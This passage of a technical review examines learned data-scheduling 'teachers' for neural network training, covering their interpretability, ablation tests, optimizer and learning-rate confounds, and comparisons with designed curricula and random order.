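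Part of this shape comes from the design. The formula that ranked the example schedules favors a move toward mathematical text, so one would expect either version to increase the share of it. The return to general text at the end is the opposite of what the formula favors, so it more likely reflects what the teacher learned from the proxy models' scores.

The 52 shares produce 52 lines, too many to take in at once. Yang and colleagues compared some of them with the findings of Wettig and colleagues, who had studied which topics help a model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in many subjects. Wettig and colleagues named science and technology, health, and politics as the three most helpful topics, and listed fashion and beauty among the harmful ones. Compared with RegMix, the teacher used more text on science, health, and people and society, and it cut back on beauty and fitness. Yang and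 colleagues conclude that the teacher's heuristics correspond to human intuition. They also suggest that pets and animals, a topic the teacher kept reducing, may matter little for general knowledge or mathematics.

### What agreement with intuition is worth

The teacher's reward includes the student's score on MMLU validation questions, so the teacher's data choices should match the findings of a study of what raises MMLU scores. The match therefore suggests that the training worked, but it is not an independent check on the quality of those choices.

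Four matches are also not many among 26 topics. If each topic were equally likely to rise or fall relative to RegMix, three named topics would all rise one time in eight, and those three would rise while a fourth fell one time in 16. The two studies use different lists of topics, so treating "people and society" as politics is a judgment.

In the same paper's sample of 20 random schedules, the mixtures that improved a small model's mathematics score tended to include more mathematical text from two categories, "hobbies and leisure" and "real estate". Perhaps these categories contain word problems about games and house prices, but that is an explanation made after seeing the result. Someone judging the teacher by intuition would probably have called an increase in real-estate text a mistake. It is unclear how much the topic choices matter, since the teacher scored about as well when it controlled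 only two shares.

A plot of a teacher's choices can look intuitive because it leaves out most of what the teacher controls. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning with Gradient Reward Signals*, Campbell and Yoon (2023) trained a teacher for a student that had to move a ball to a target with a simulated robot hand. The teacher chose the starting position for each attempt, and its reward was the size of the student's gradients. Over time the teacher placed the ball farther from the target, and Campbell and Yoon concluded that it had correctly learned to set harder tasks. But they note that the teacher also controlled the hand's initial position and velocity. If the hand started in a better position in later tasks, those tasks may have been no harder. They could have checked by giving early and late tasks to the same frozen student and comparing its success rates.

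Intuition can also explain opposite results. Fan and colleagues' teacher tended to select hard images but easy reviews, and they found a plausible reason for each. Agreement between a schedule and intuition would be more convincing if researchers wrote down the schedule they expected before looking at the plot.

### Disturbing the inputs

Researchers can also alter a trained teacher's inputs slightly and see whether its choices change. El-Bouri, Eyre and colleagues (2020) did this as one of several tests in *Student-Teacher Curriculum Learning via Reinforcement Learning*. Their student predicts which of seven groups of hospital wards will admit an emergency patient. They sorted the training records from typical patients to unusual ones by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a record lies from the average, taking into account how the measurements vary together.

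The teacher outputs a position in the ranking and a width. If it outputs 30 and 50, the student trains on records 5 to 55. The teacher's input summarizes the student's weights with two numbers for each row of a weight matrix, both measured against a fixed reference vector. El-Bouri and colleagues trained 10,000 students one after another, which gave the teacher a million recorded choices to learn from.

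El-Bouri and colleagues then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the summary at every step. The details of the teacher's choices changed, but the plotted schedule kept its overall shape on the hospital data and on two other datasets. They took this as a sign that the teacher has learned a strategy that depends on the student's state.

The noise test cannot establish that the student's state affects the teacher's choices, because a teacher that ignored its input and followed a fixed timetable would pass perfectly. Stability under noise shows only that small errors in the input do little harm, and whether 0.1 is a small error depends on the usual size of the numbers in the summary. A better test would be to substitute the state of a student at a different stage of training and see whether the teacher's choices change to suit it.

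An experiment in the appendix gives better evidence that the teacher responds to the student. Using a simpler version of the teacher, the researchers lowered the student's learning rate and restarted training from the same initial weights. The schedule still moved from typical to unusual patients, but much more slowly, whereas a fixed timetable would have kept the same pace. This reasoning assumes that the same trained teacher produced both schedules.

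El-Bouri and colleagues also trained teachers under a constraint that cut the batch to a single example 999 times out of 1,000. On CIFAR-10, the unconstrained teacher started noisily, then moved fairly smoothly from the low end of the ranking to the high end. The constrained teacher jumped rapidly and chaotically between the two ends. The researchers suggest that single examples give noisy gradients, so the teacher must keep switching to train the student effectively.

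On MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records from which the student predicts deaths, the constraint had the opposite effect. The unconstrained teacher jumped around early in training, while the constrained one moved gradually down the ranking. Noisy gradients can explain both results only if the tasks also differ in some other way.

The hospital schedule also contains sudden jumps to unusual patients. El-Bouri and colleagues suggest that these push the student out of a local minimum, a point where any small change to the parameters increases the loss. In the run they describe, a jump just before step 4,000 lowered the student's accuracy and no improvement followed. Another, before step 7,000, also lowered accuracy, but the student then reached its best result, 62 per cent. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because only one of the two jumps was followed by an improvement, and accuracy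 might have risen without it.

The researchers are more cautious about transfer, and say they do not know why it works. When they used the hospital teacher on MIMIC-III without further training, it began with small batches and then enlarged them, as teachers trained on MIMIC-III do. Its students averaged 67 per cent accuracy, compared with 70 per cent for students of a teacher trained for the task.

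### How training can keep a teacher readable

In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) looked for the source of the problem in how teachers are trained. A teacher and student that learn together can settle on a private code, in which a picture of a giraffe could mean "dog". Machine teaching theorists call these coding tricks and have long tried to rule them out, for instance by requiring that the student still learn the concept when given additional valid examples.

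Milli and colleagues proposed training in two steps. They first train the student on random examples of each concept. They then freeze it and train the teacher to choose examples for it. Because the frozen student already interprets examples in the ordinary way, the teacher has to find ordinary examples that are especially informative. (The student here is a recurrent network that revises its guess after each example while its parameters stay fixed. The teacher receives the true concept and the student's latest guess.)

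In one task, the concepts are combinations of size, color, shape and border, and the teacher shows two images. An intuitive way to teach "red" is to show a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, which have only their color in common. With three sizes, two shapes and two kinds of border, the probability that two random red images differ in all three is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in six. Random pairs are more likely to differ in every free property when the concept leaves fewer of them free. In another task, the concepts are categories in a hierarchy, and the intuitive strategy is to show two images whose narrowest shared category is the concept, such as an orangutan and a siamang for "ape".

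| Share of choices that match the intuitive strategy | Two-step training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of properties (36% for random pairs) | 87% | 0% |
| Categories in a hierarchy | 100% | At most 20% |

The zero is the most informative result. A teacher that chose carelessly would match about as often as random pairs do, so the jointly trained teacher must have been following some other system. The researchers also tried joint training with a student that had already learned from random examples, but the teacher was no easier to interpret. Keeping the student fixed while the teacher learns therefore seems to matter, and a sensible starting point is not enough.

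The readable examples also helped people, though modestly. Among 80 people who learned combinations of properties, those who saw the teacher's examples classified 76 per cent of new images correctly, against 71 per cent for those who saw random examples. In a group of 60 who learned concepts made up of two typical line lengths, people got the whole concept right 18 per cent of the time with the teacher and 8 per cent without. Many seem to have assumed that lengths between the two examples also belonged to the concept, so an example that informs one learner can mislead another with different assumptions.

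Milli and colleagues used small, artificial tasks and trained their teacher by gradients rather than reinforcement learning, but their result suggests where to expect unreadable schedules. The 2018 teacher is paired with a new student in every episode, and each student learns from real labeled data by ordinary gradient descent, so teacher and student have little chance to develop a private code. The 2020 reweighting teacher learned alongside one student and used that student's hidden layer, and it harmed other students' learning. The risk may be greatest when one model is both teacher and student and both roles keep changing, as in SEAL.

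### A rule that fits on one graph

How easy a teacher is to understand may depend more on its inputs than on its size. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) trains a network that takes a single number, an example's loss, and returns a weight between 0 and 1. With 100 hidden units, the network has 301 parameters, nearly as many as the 2018 teacher. But because the loss is its only input, one graph can show its complete weighting rule at a given point in training.

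The graph also allows a direct comparison with hand-written rules. Self-paced learning gives a step that drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold λ. Focal loss, a common choice when some classes are rare, gives a curve that rises with the loss. The learned curves followed each pattern where expected. When the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, the curve rose, giving more weight to examples with high losses, which often belong to rare classes. With random noise in 40 per cent of the labels, the curve fell, so examples with suspiciously high losses counted for less. On a real-world dataset, the curve was more complicated than either rule would produce.

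Shu and colleagues also explain what changes the curve. They train their network with gradients from a small, clean and balanced set, which has ten images per class in the imbalance experiments. As in Ding and Ye's calculation, the result depends on whether gradients agree. The weight at an example's loss tends to rise if the example's gradient points the same way as the average gradient on the clean set, and to fall if the two conflict.

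Like self-paced learning, the weighting network uses only the loss, so it cannot distinguish a mislabeled image from a correct but unusual one with the same loss. A single curve therefore can't be ideal for a dataset with both rare classes and wrong labels. *CMW-Net* (2022) addresses this by making the weight depend on the class as well as the loss, but then one curve no longer describes the rule. Even when the weight depends only on the loss, a full description needs a series of graphs, because the weighting network and the student learn at the same time.

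### A schedule built from a model's internal features

*Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach to readability, SAERL, which schedules mathematics problems for training language models. SAERL is a fixed procedure that runs before training starts, so it is not a reinforcement-learning teacher. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal activity as a short list of active features from a very large dictionary. Individual features often respond to something recognizable, such as problems about primes and congruences.

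The procedure keeps 44,510 of about 103,000 problems. It gives priority to those that would change a small model's features strongly and in different ways, and it adds the problems that the small model never solves. It then groups the problems into ten clusters by the features they activate and predicts each problem's difficulty, mainly from the same features. It sorts each cluster from easy to hard and rotates through the clusters. Each batch of 128 problems comes from one cluster, except for a few swapped with a batch from another cluster.

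SAERL records each problem's cluster, predicted difficulty, batch and any exchange, so anyone can trace how the problem reached its place in the schedule. Jing and colleagues used these records to compare an early, a middle and a late stretch of training. Mean difficulty rose from 3.92 to 5.86 and then 8.22. The share of the cluster they call abstract algebra and proof fell from 15.5 per cent in the early stretch to 2.8 per cent in the middle, while the share of a calculus cluster grew from 6.9 per cent in the early stretch to 25.6 per cent in the late one.

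The cluster names in this description are approximate, although the numbers are exact. An agent based on GPT-5.4 drafted the names, and the researchers reviewed them. Naming each cluster after its most common topic in the dataset's own classification would fit only 11 per cent of the problems. Jing and colleagues say that the clusters reflect a mixture of topic, format and type of solution. They also warn that one feature can respond in different contexts and that one mathematical pattern can be spread over several features. To analyse which features predict difficulty, they fitted a separate model rather than using the one that orders the problems.

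The features seem to help the student as well as the reader. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks for a student with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All problems in random order | 49.5% |
| Batches by cluster only | 49.8% |
| Easy-to-hard order only | 50.9% |
| Both order and batches | 52.5% |
| Both, but based on raw internal activity | 50.3% |
| Selection of problems only | 52.4% |
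| Selection, order and batches | 52.6% |

Selection alone or scheduling alone provides nearly the whole gain in final accuracy, and combining them adds little. The gain from order and batches is also less certain than it appears, because more than half of it comes from AIME24, where the student solved 12 of 30 problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with nine after ordinary training.

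### Copying a teacher into a decision tree

When a teacher is too hard to read directly, a readable copy of it might help. A decision tree suits this purpose because it chooses an action through a series of threshold tests, such as whether the loss rank is above 0.8. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard procedure for copying a policy into a tree. The procedure collects situations that the policy encounters and fits a tree to the policy's actions in them. It then lets the tree act, adds the new situations that arise, with the policy's action for each, and fits the tree again. This repetition is necessary because a small error by the tree can lead to situations that the policy would never have encountered.

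No published work appears to have done this for a teacher that schedules training data. The nearest examples copy policies for other tasks, with mixed results. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), the tree scored slightly lower than the original network on a pole-balancing task (488 against 500) and much lower with a simulated running robot (5,023 against 8,898), but higher on a moon-landing task (233 against 149).

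*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) also reports that trees can outperform the network they copy. One likely reason is that the network, unlike the trees, chooses partly at random and sometimes picks a poor action. Such a tree may be more useful than the network, but its better score means that it does not describe the network exactly. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) uses a tree that only partially copies a supervising language model. People can print and audit the tree, which takes over a decision only after the model has confirmed the rule in more than one episode. Cases without a trusted rule still go to the model.

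The 2018 teacher would be a convenient first case because it has named inputs, only two actions and thousands of decisions in every run. But counting how often the tree and the teacher agree would be misleading. An untrained teacher randomly keeps about 88 per cent of examples, so a tree that kept everything would match it that often. The tree should copy the probability of keeping each example. It should then teach a new student in place of the network, much as Lu and colleagues trained new agents with their formula.

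Other teachers would be harder to copy with a decision tree. The Data Mixing Agent takes in the whole history of mixtures and outputs 52 shares, so the tree would probably have to be very large. The teacher in *Actor-Curator* works from the text of a problem, so someone would first have to decide which properties of the text the tree can use.

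## Whether the visible pattern causes the gain

A schedule can be easy to read even when its visible pattern isn't what makes it work. Weber and colleagues found such a case when they tried to replicate a teacher from computer vision and extend it to text. The teacher's schedule looked like an ordinary curriculum and the student learned faster with it, but which examples the teacher favored made no difference.

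### A teacher that weights examples over time

*Teaching with Commentaries* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original teacher. A commentary is learned information that helps train a model and can be stored with a dataset and reused. One kind is a network that takes an image and the number of training steps so far, and returns a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the student's loss on that image. Raghu and colleagues trained this network by backpropagating through whole student runs, as Wu and colleagues had done for their loss teacher. The runs were only 1,500 steps long for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

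The learned weights looked sensible in a test where the student sorted pictures of the digit 1 by the direction they leaned. When the two classes had clearly separate angles, the teacher gave the most weight to digits near the boundary. When the angles overlapped, it gave little weight to the digits in the overlap, which could belong to either class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, students learned faster with the teacher over 25,000 steps, and so did two larger networks that had not been used to train it.

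Raghu and colleagues also tried a teacher that received the image but not the step number. Students learned more slowly with it than with the full teacher, so changing the weights over time evidently matters. But this ablation cannot show whether the choice of which images get higher weights also matters.

### Taking the data out of the schedule

Weber and colleagues reproduced the faster learning on CIFAR. They then trained similar teachers for GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and used them while fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. All the teachers assigned low weights that differed widely between examples early on, and higher, more uniform weights later. On MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, the teacher favored low-loss examples early on and brought in high-loss ones later, as self-paced learning does. It also favored long inputs at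 first and added short ones later.

The researchers then replaced each example's weight with the average weight of its batch. If a batch of four had weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, all four would get 0.5. This removes the teacher's preferences among the examples in a batch but keeps the rise in the average weight over time. The CIFAR-10 student learned just as fast as before.

They then replaced the teacher with hand-written formulas that depend only on the step number. Some formulas with rising weights produced a similar gain, falling weights slowed the student down, and a constant weight of 0.5 had no effect. A rising weight can therefore produce the gain without any information about the data.

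### Why rising weights speed up Adam

The explanation lies in Adam, the optimizer that trained these students. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both start at zero, which makes them too small at first. At step t, Adam corrects this by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. Writing m̂ and v̂ for the corrected averages, the parameter then moves by

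η · m̂/√v̂

in the direction that lowers the loss. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the gradient never changes, m̂ = g and √v̂ is the size of g, so the ratio has size 1 however large or small the gradient is. This is why a constant weight of 0.5 makes no difference.

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m̂ mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and v̂ the last thousand. When gradients grow, m̂ rises quickly, but √v̂ rises more slowly because it still includes the small early gradients. The ratio m̂/√v̂ then exceeds 1, and the student takes larger steps.

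Weber and colleagues illustrate this with a single parameter whose gradient rises steadily and then levels off. Suppose the gradient is 1 at step 1, 2 at step 2 and so on up to 100, and then stays at 100. At step 100, m̂ is 91.0, about nine steps behind the gradient. v̂ averages the squares of all the gradients so far with almost equal weight, which gives about 3,468, so √v̂ is 58.9. The step is therefore 91.0/58.9 = 1.55 times its normal size.

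| Step | Gradient | m̂ | √v̂ | Step size, usual settings | Step size, β₁ = β₂ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 50 | 41.3 | 29.5 | 1.40 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 100 | 91.0 | 58.9 | 1.55 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 100 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 1.20 | 0.97 |

The boost continues after the gradient levels off, and the step is still 20 per cent too large a hundred steps later. With equal βs there is no boost, because both averages then weight past steps in the same way and the square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.

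Weber and colleagues checked that this happens in real students. The CIFAR-10 student took larger steps with the teacher than without it while the weights were rising most steeply. When they set both βs to 0.99, the difference in step size disappeared, and so did the gain in accuracy.

Larger steps are equivalent to a higher learning rate, which anyone can set directly. The researchers trained students at learning rates spanning three orders of magnitude, and the teacher helped only at very low ones. At the best rate, plain Adam did as well as the teacher. This may also explain why the teacher learned rising weights. In the replication, the students used to train the teacher had a learning rate of only 0.0001 and 1,500 steps to improve, so anything that enlarged their steps probably reduced the held-out loss.

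The schedule caused the faster learning through its average over time. The preference for easy examples, which makes the schedule look like a curriculum, had no measurable effect. The replication did not cover the leaning digits, where the teacher's choice of examples may well have mattered.

### Designed curricula at two learning rates

A curriculum can have this effect without explicit weights, because difficulty is often related to gradient size. In RoBERTa, examples with higher losses tended to produce larger gradients, so a curriculum that moves from low to high loss also tends to move from small to large gradients. Weber and colleagues tested two designed curricula on MRPC, one based on input length and the other on loss. Each started with 30 per cent of the ranked data and added 10 percentage points at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the variation between runs.

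| Learning rate | Curriculum | After 750 steps | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.000004) | None | 77.8 ± 1.5 | 88.2 ± 0.6 |
| | Length | 82.8 ± 1.1 | 87.8 ± 0.5 |
| | Loss | 84.2 ± 0.5 | 88.4 ± 0.7 |
| Good (0.00002) | None | 87.6 ± 1.4 | 90.1 ± 0.3 |
| | Length | 83.2 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 1.4 |
| | Loss | 79.5 ± 9.6 | 90.0 ± 0.9 |

At the low learning rate, the loss curriculum gained 6.4 points after 750 steps, while raising the rate without a curriculum gained 9.8. At the good rate, both curricula slowed the student down and results varied much more between runs, as expected if the steps had become too large. Setting the two βs equal removed the curricula's early advantage at the low rate.

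At the good rate, the length curriculum's lower early score may have a second cause. This curriculum added data only every 300 steps, so at step 750 the student was still training on half of the ranked data. The loss curriculum had been using all the data since step 350, so missing data cannot explain its lower score. By the end, the differences at either rate were small compared with the variation between runs.

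### How far this reaches reinforcement-learning teachers

A teacher trained by reinforcement learning still has an incentive to compensate for a low learning rate. Fan and colleagues rewarded their 2018 teacher for how fast the student learned, so if the student's steps were too small, a teacher that could enlarge them would get more reward. This teacher would have to do so by choosing which examples to drop, because it never scales a loss.

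The interaction with Adam cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the student there used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which averages past gradients but does not divide by an average of their squares. On IMDB the student did use Adam, and the teacher moved from easy reviews to hard ones, an order in which gradients tend to grow. Adam may therefore have contributed to the gain. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the self-paced baseline also moved from easy to hard with Adam, and its student learned more slowly.

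For MNIST, Fan and colleagues name Adam as the optimizer in the main text but SGD with momentum in the appendix. This contradiction matters because they tested the teacher without some of its inputs only on MNIST.

Even with Adam ruled out, a higher effective learning rate could explain the gain. In SGD the step is proportional to the gradient, and the teacher on the image tasks dropped mostly easy images, which have small gradients. Suppose half the images in a batch have almost no gradient and the other half have an average gradient of G. With a learning rate of η, a step without the teacher is about η·G/2. If the teacher drops the easy half and waits until hard images fill the batch, the step is about η·G, as if the learning rate had doubled. Fan and colleagues did not test for this effect, so its size is unknown.

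Fan and colleagues' random-dropping baseline, RandTeach, cannot show whether the gain comes from the teacher's choice of examples or from a change in step size, because it removes both. Dropping images at random keeps the same mixture of easy and hard images, and so the same average step size. Averaging the weights within a batch removed only the choice of examples. A large step-size effect is less likely on CIFAR-10, because Fan and colleagues used the learning rates from the original ResNet paper, starting at 0.1 and dividing by ten after 32,000 and 48,000 updates, and their untaught student matched published accuracy. But those rates were meant to give good final accuracy, while the teacher's gain was in speed.

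Some later teachers set the learning rate explicitly. In SEAL's puzzle experiment, it is one of the settings the model writes, so part of the gain may come from ordinary tuning.

### Data order and learning-rate decay in pre-training

Most language models train with a learning rate that falls toward zero. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rate acts as a weight on the data, since each step is roughly the learning rate times the gradient. A curriculum that saves the best text for last therefore gives that text the least weight. In the paper's standard runs, the rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, so the last text counted for about a three-hundredth as much as text seen at the peak rate.

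The experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens of web text either in random order or sorted from low to high quality by an automatic score. With a constant learning rate, sorting clearly lowered the held-out loss. With a standard learning-rate decay, the advantage nearly disappeared, and it shrank further as the decay became longer or deeper. The held-out text was high quality, which favors any order that ends with similar text, so the benchmark scores are a fairer test. The table gives the average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

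| Learning rate | Final model | Random order | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay (falls throughout) | Last checkpoint | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then decay | Last checkpoint | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant | Average of last six checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Averaging checkpoints reduces noise in the parameters, as learning-rate decay does, but without shrinking the steps on the best text. Luo and colleagues also tuned the final learning rate separately for each order. Random order did best with a final rate near 0.00001, while sorted data did best near 0.001, a third of the peak rate. Sorted data still did better when each order used its best rate. Combining mild decay with averaging brought sorted data's lead over random order with standard decay to 1.64 points.

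This is the opposite of the result on MRPC, where tuning the baseline removed the curriculum's advantage. In pre-training, the usual settings suited random order, so using them for both orders hid a benefit of sorting. A shared learning rate can therefore bias a comparison in either direction.

The learning rate schedule can even reverse the ranking of data schedules, according to *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), which reports more than 250 runs. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion tokens, which included a fixed amount of mathematical text. One schedule kept all the mathematics for a final stretch with nothing else in it, while others started the mathematics earlier and mixed it with web text. With everything else the same, mixing gave a lower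 final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this stage, but the unmixed final stretch did best when the rate stayed constant.

Starting the mathematics earlier can increase its influence when the learning rate is falling. Suppose that mathematics makes up a tenth of the tokens and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. If the mathematics fills the final tenth of training, its average learning rate is 5 per cent of the peak. If it is mixed half and half over the final fifth, the average is 10 per cent, so the same text has about twice the total influence, although other text now accompanies it. A constant learning rate gives no such benefit, and starting early only leaves more time for noise to build up afterwards.

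The researchers then kept the data schedule fixed and varied the start of the decay. In all 19 sweeps, the best decay began well after mathematics entered the training data. For the 630-million-parameter model, the best decay covered the last 40 per cent of the mathematics period when mathematics was added abruptly, and the last 20 per cent when its share rose gradually.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test with four runs, combining two learning-rate schedules with two data schedules. One data schedule adds extra curated text in the final 10 per cent of training, and the other doesn't. The best score, 38.10, came from adding the curated text and keeping the learning rate constant until that final stretch. With cosine decay, the same text slightly lowered the score. If the researchers had tried only cosine decay, they might have concluded that late curated text was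 useless.

In theory, the order may not matter at all. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, analyze a linear model that learns from a little clean data and a lot of noisy data. At time t, the value of using clean data is proportional to

K(T − t)/b(t)²

where T is the end of training, b(t) is the batch size and K gives the share of the noise from time t that remains at the end. For one typical setting, K(u) = (u + 1)^(−1.5), so noise from 99 time units before the end has a thousandth of the influence of noise at the very end. With a constant batch size, clean data should therefore come last. But if the batch size grows in proportion to √K, b² also grows a thousandfold over those 99 units, the score is the same at all times, and every placement of the clean data gives the same final error. In problems where noise is the main obstacle, this is also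 the best batch schedule for data of uniform quality. A plot of the data order could then show a striking pattern that has no effect on the student.

These results matter for teachers that set a data mixture. A teacher such as the Data Mixing Agent learns from proxy models trained with a particular learning-rate schedule. The best time to add mathematical text may depend on that schedule, so a mixture plan that worked for the proxies may work poorly for a student whose learning rate falls differently. This is an inference, but it is easy to test by training two students on the same planned mixtures with different learning-rate decays.

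### Tests for a learned schedule

The cases above suggest a set of tests for any teacher that appears to help.

| Test | Procedure | If the gain remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | Search for the best learning rate separately with and without the teacher | The teacher does more than correct a poor learning rate |
| Shuffled choices | Within each batch, assign the teacher's weights or keep-or-drop decisions to examples at random | The choice among those examples does not matter |
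| Matched drop rate | Drop the same share of examples in each epoch, at random | The amount dropped is enough |
| Matched step size | Train on random examples, but rescale each step to the length recorded with the teacher | Larger or smaller steps are enough |
| Replayed schedule | Give the recorded schedule to a new student with different starting weights | The teacher need not respond to the individual student |
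| Another optimizer | Repeat with SGD, or with equal βs in Adam, and tune again | Adam's unequal averages are not the cause |

Researchers have applied several of these tests to designed curricula. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 language models on text ordered by measures such as length and variety of vocabulary. Some models peaked before the end of the curriculum, when they had seen only the easier text. Their gain might have come from leaving out the harder text, so the researchers shuffled the text used up to the peak and trained new models on it. These did better than models trained on an ordinary random sample, but worse than models trained on the same text in order, so both selection and order helped.

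Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0002, in all their main runs, so a better rate might still close the gap. The interaction with Adam is a less likely explanation, because they set β₂ to 0.95. With that value, the rising gradient in the earlier example makes the update at step 100 only 9 per cent larger, and a rise spread over thousands of steps would have almost no effect.

Reversing a curriculum is a common test, but it changes several things at once. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that a small language model trained on the same scored text in reverse order was less accurate for most of training. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) reports a similar drop for two image networks trained using SGD with momentum, so Adam cannot be the cause there. The direction of the curriculum evidently matters in both cases.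 But reversing it also reverses any trend in gradient size and, when the learning rate varies, changes which examples are trained on at a high rate.

Holding the settings constant is not enough to isolate the effect of data order either. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compares orders for fine-tuning with the same data, objective, budget and optimization procedure, and attributes the differences to "data ordering alone". The MRPC comparison also used the same low learning rate with and without a curriculum, but the curriculum's advantage disappeared at a better rate.

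The optimizer also carries information from one part of a schedule to the next, because Adam's running averages of gradients still reflect the earlier data after the data change. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that ablations rarely separate this effect from the effect of the data, and proposes swapping curricula while freezing the optimizer's state, or swapping the state while keeping the curriculum fixed.

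No published study appears to have run the whole set of tests on a reinforcement-learning teacher. Doing so for the 2018 teacher on MNIST would take little computation. Trying five learning rates with and without the teacher, five times each, takes 50 student runs, about as many as it took to train the teacher.

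## How learned schedules compare with designed ones and with random order

If training a teacher takes 50 student runs, a fair comparison also gives the baseline 50 runs to tune its learning rate or try a few simple schedules, which would improve ordinary training considerably. Most of the large comparisons leave out learned teachers, but they show what results those teachers have to beat.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

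A method that is tuned more than its baseline can appear better even when it isn't. Measured accuracy varies from run to run, so the best of many schedules will usually beat a baseline that ran once. For example, if 180 schedules have the same true accuracy and their measured results have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best result will on average be about 2.7 standard deviations, or half a point, above the true accuracy.

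A comparison of schedules should count all the compute each one needs, including training the teacher, scoring the examples and running any proxy models. The students being compared should train on the same data for the same number of steps, unless the question is which data to leave out. Comparisons should also measure training speed and final accuracy separately, because one can improve without the other, as happened with the 2018 keep-or-drop teacher on CIFAR-10.

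Results from separate papers rarely meet these conditions. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, does not rank methods because the papers it covers differ in data, models, settings and tests. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* reports that curriculum papers also often omit how they scored difficulty or how often they recomputed the schedule.

### The large test on images

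Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) addressed the tuning problem in *When Do Curricula Work?* They trained more than 25,000 image classifiers and gave ordinary training as many attempts at a good result as the curricula had.

The study ranked images by how consistently a model classifies each one correctly when trained without it. It then built 180 pacing rules by combining six shapes with five starting amounts of data and six durations. Each rule was tried with easy images first, with hard images first and in random order. In the random version, the training set still grows, but images join it in no particular order. The study ran each combination of rule and order three times. For the baseline, it split 540 ordinary training runs into 180 groups of three and took the group with the best average.

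Many schedules beat the average ordinary run on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but none was significantly better than the best of the 180 groups of ordinary runs. The three orders did about equally well. On CIFAR-10, the highest average came from a growing training set in random order. The result was the same on Food-101, which has 75,000 larger training photographs.

One reason may be that ordinary training already acts as a kind of curriculum. Without any imposed schedule, similar networks learned to classify the images in much the same order. Showing easy images first left this order largely unchanged, while starting with hard ones changed it but made little difference to final accuracy.

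The two exceptions were short training and noisy labels. When training lasted one or five epochs, easy-first schedules beat ordinary training, but hard-first schedules did not. With one epoch's worth of steps, gradually adding images in random order also helped, so some of the benefit came from repeating a small set of images. With 20 to 80 per cent of the labels scrambled, easy-first schedules won by a large margin. But the best pacing rules at 20 and 60 per cent noise never used the mislabeled images, so the gain came from filtering rather than order.

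Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, and much of it is noisy, so the exceptions may be more relevant to them than the main result. The study also fixed every ranking before training, so it did not test self-paced or learned schedules. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) raises the possibility that order matters mainly when the exact sequence is fixed, and that shuffling within each stage of a curriculum hides the effect.

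### Fixed orders for language models

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, ran a similar test on reasoning. They generated arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles whose difficulty depends on their structure, such as the number of inference steps. They trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, on the lower difficulty levels and tested them on higher ones. Some learned from worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. Every schedule had the same number of updates.

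The table shows percentage accuracy on the hardest arithmetic problems after reinforcement learning. In "chain" problems, each step uses the result of the previous one, while "part-whole" problems combine many quantities in a single inference.

| Student and problem type | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, chain | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, chain | 44 | 87 | 87 |
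| Qwen3-0.6B, chain | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, part-whole | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, part-whole | 10 | 87 | 85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, part-whole | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Training raised accuracy by as much as 77 points, and the order changed the result by at most two. Hard-to-easy and mixed schedules gave similar results. Random order worked even for Llama-3.2-1B on part-whole problems, although the model at first solved only 4 to 10 per cent of problems at the four hardest training levels. Mordig and colleagues caution that a curriculum might still speed up learning without changing the final accuracy, or matter more for larger models.

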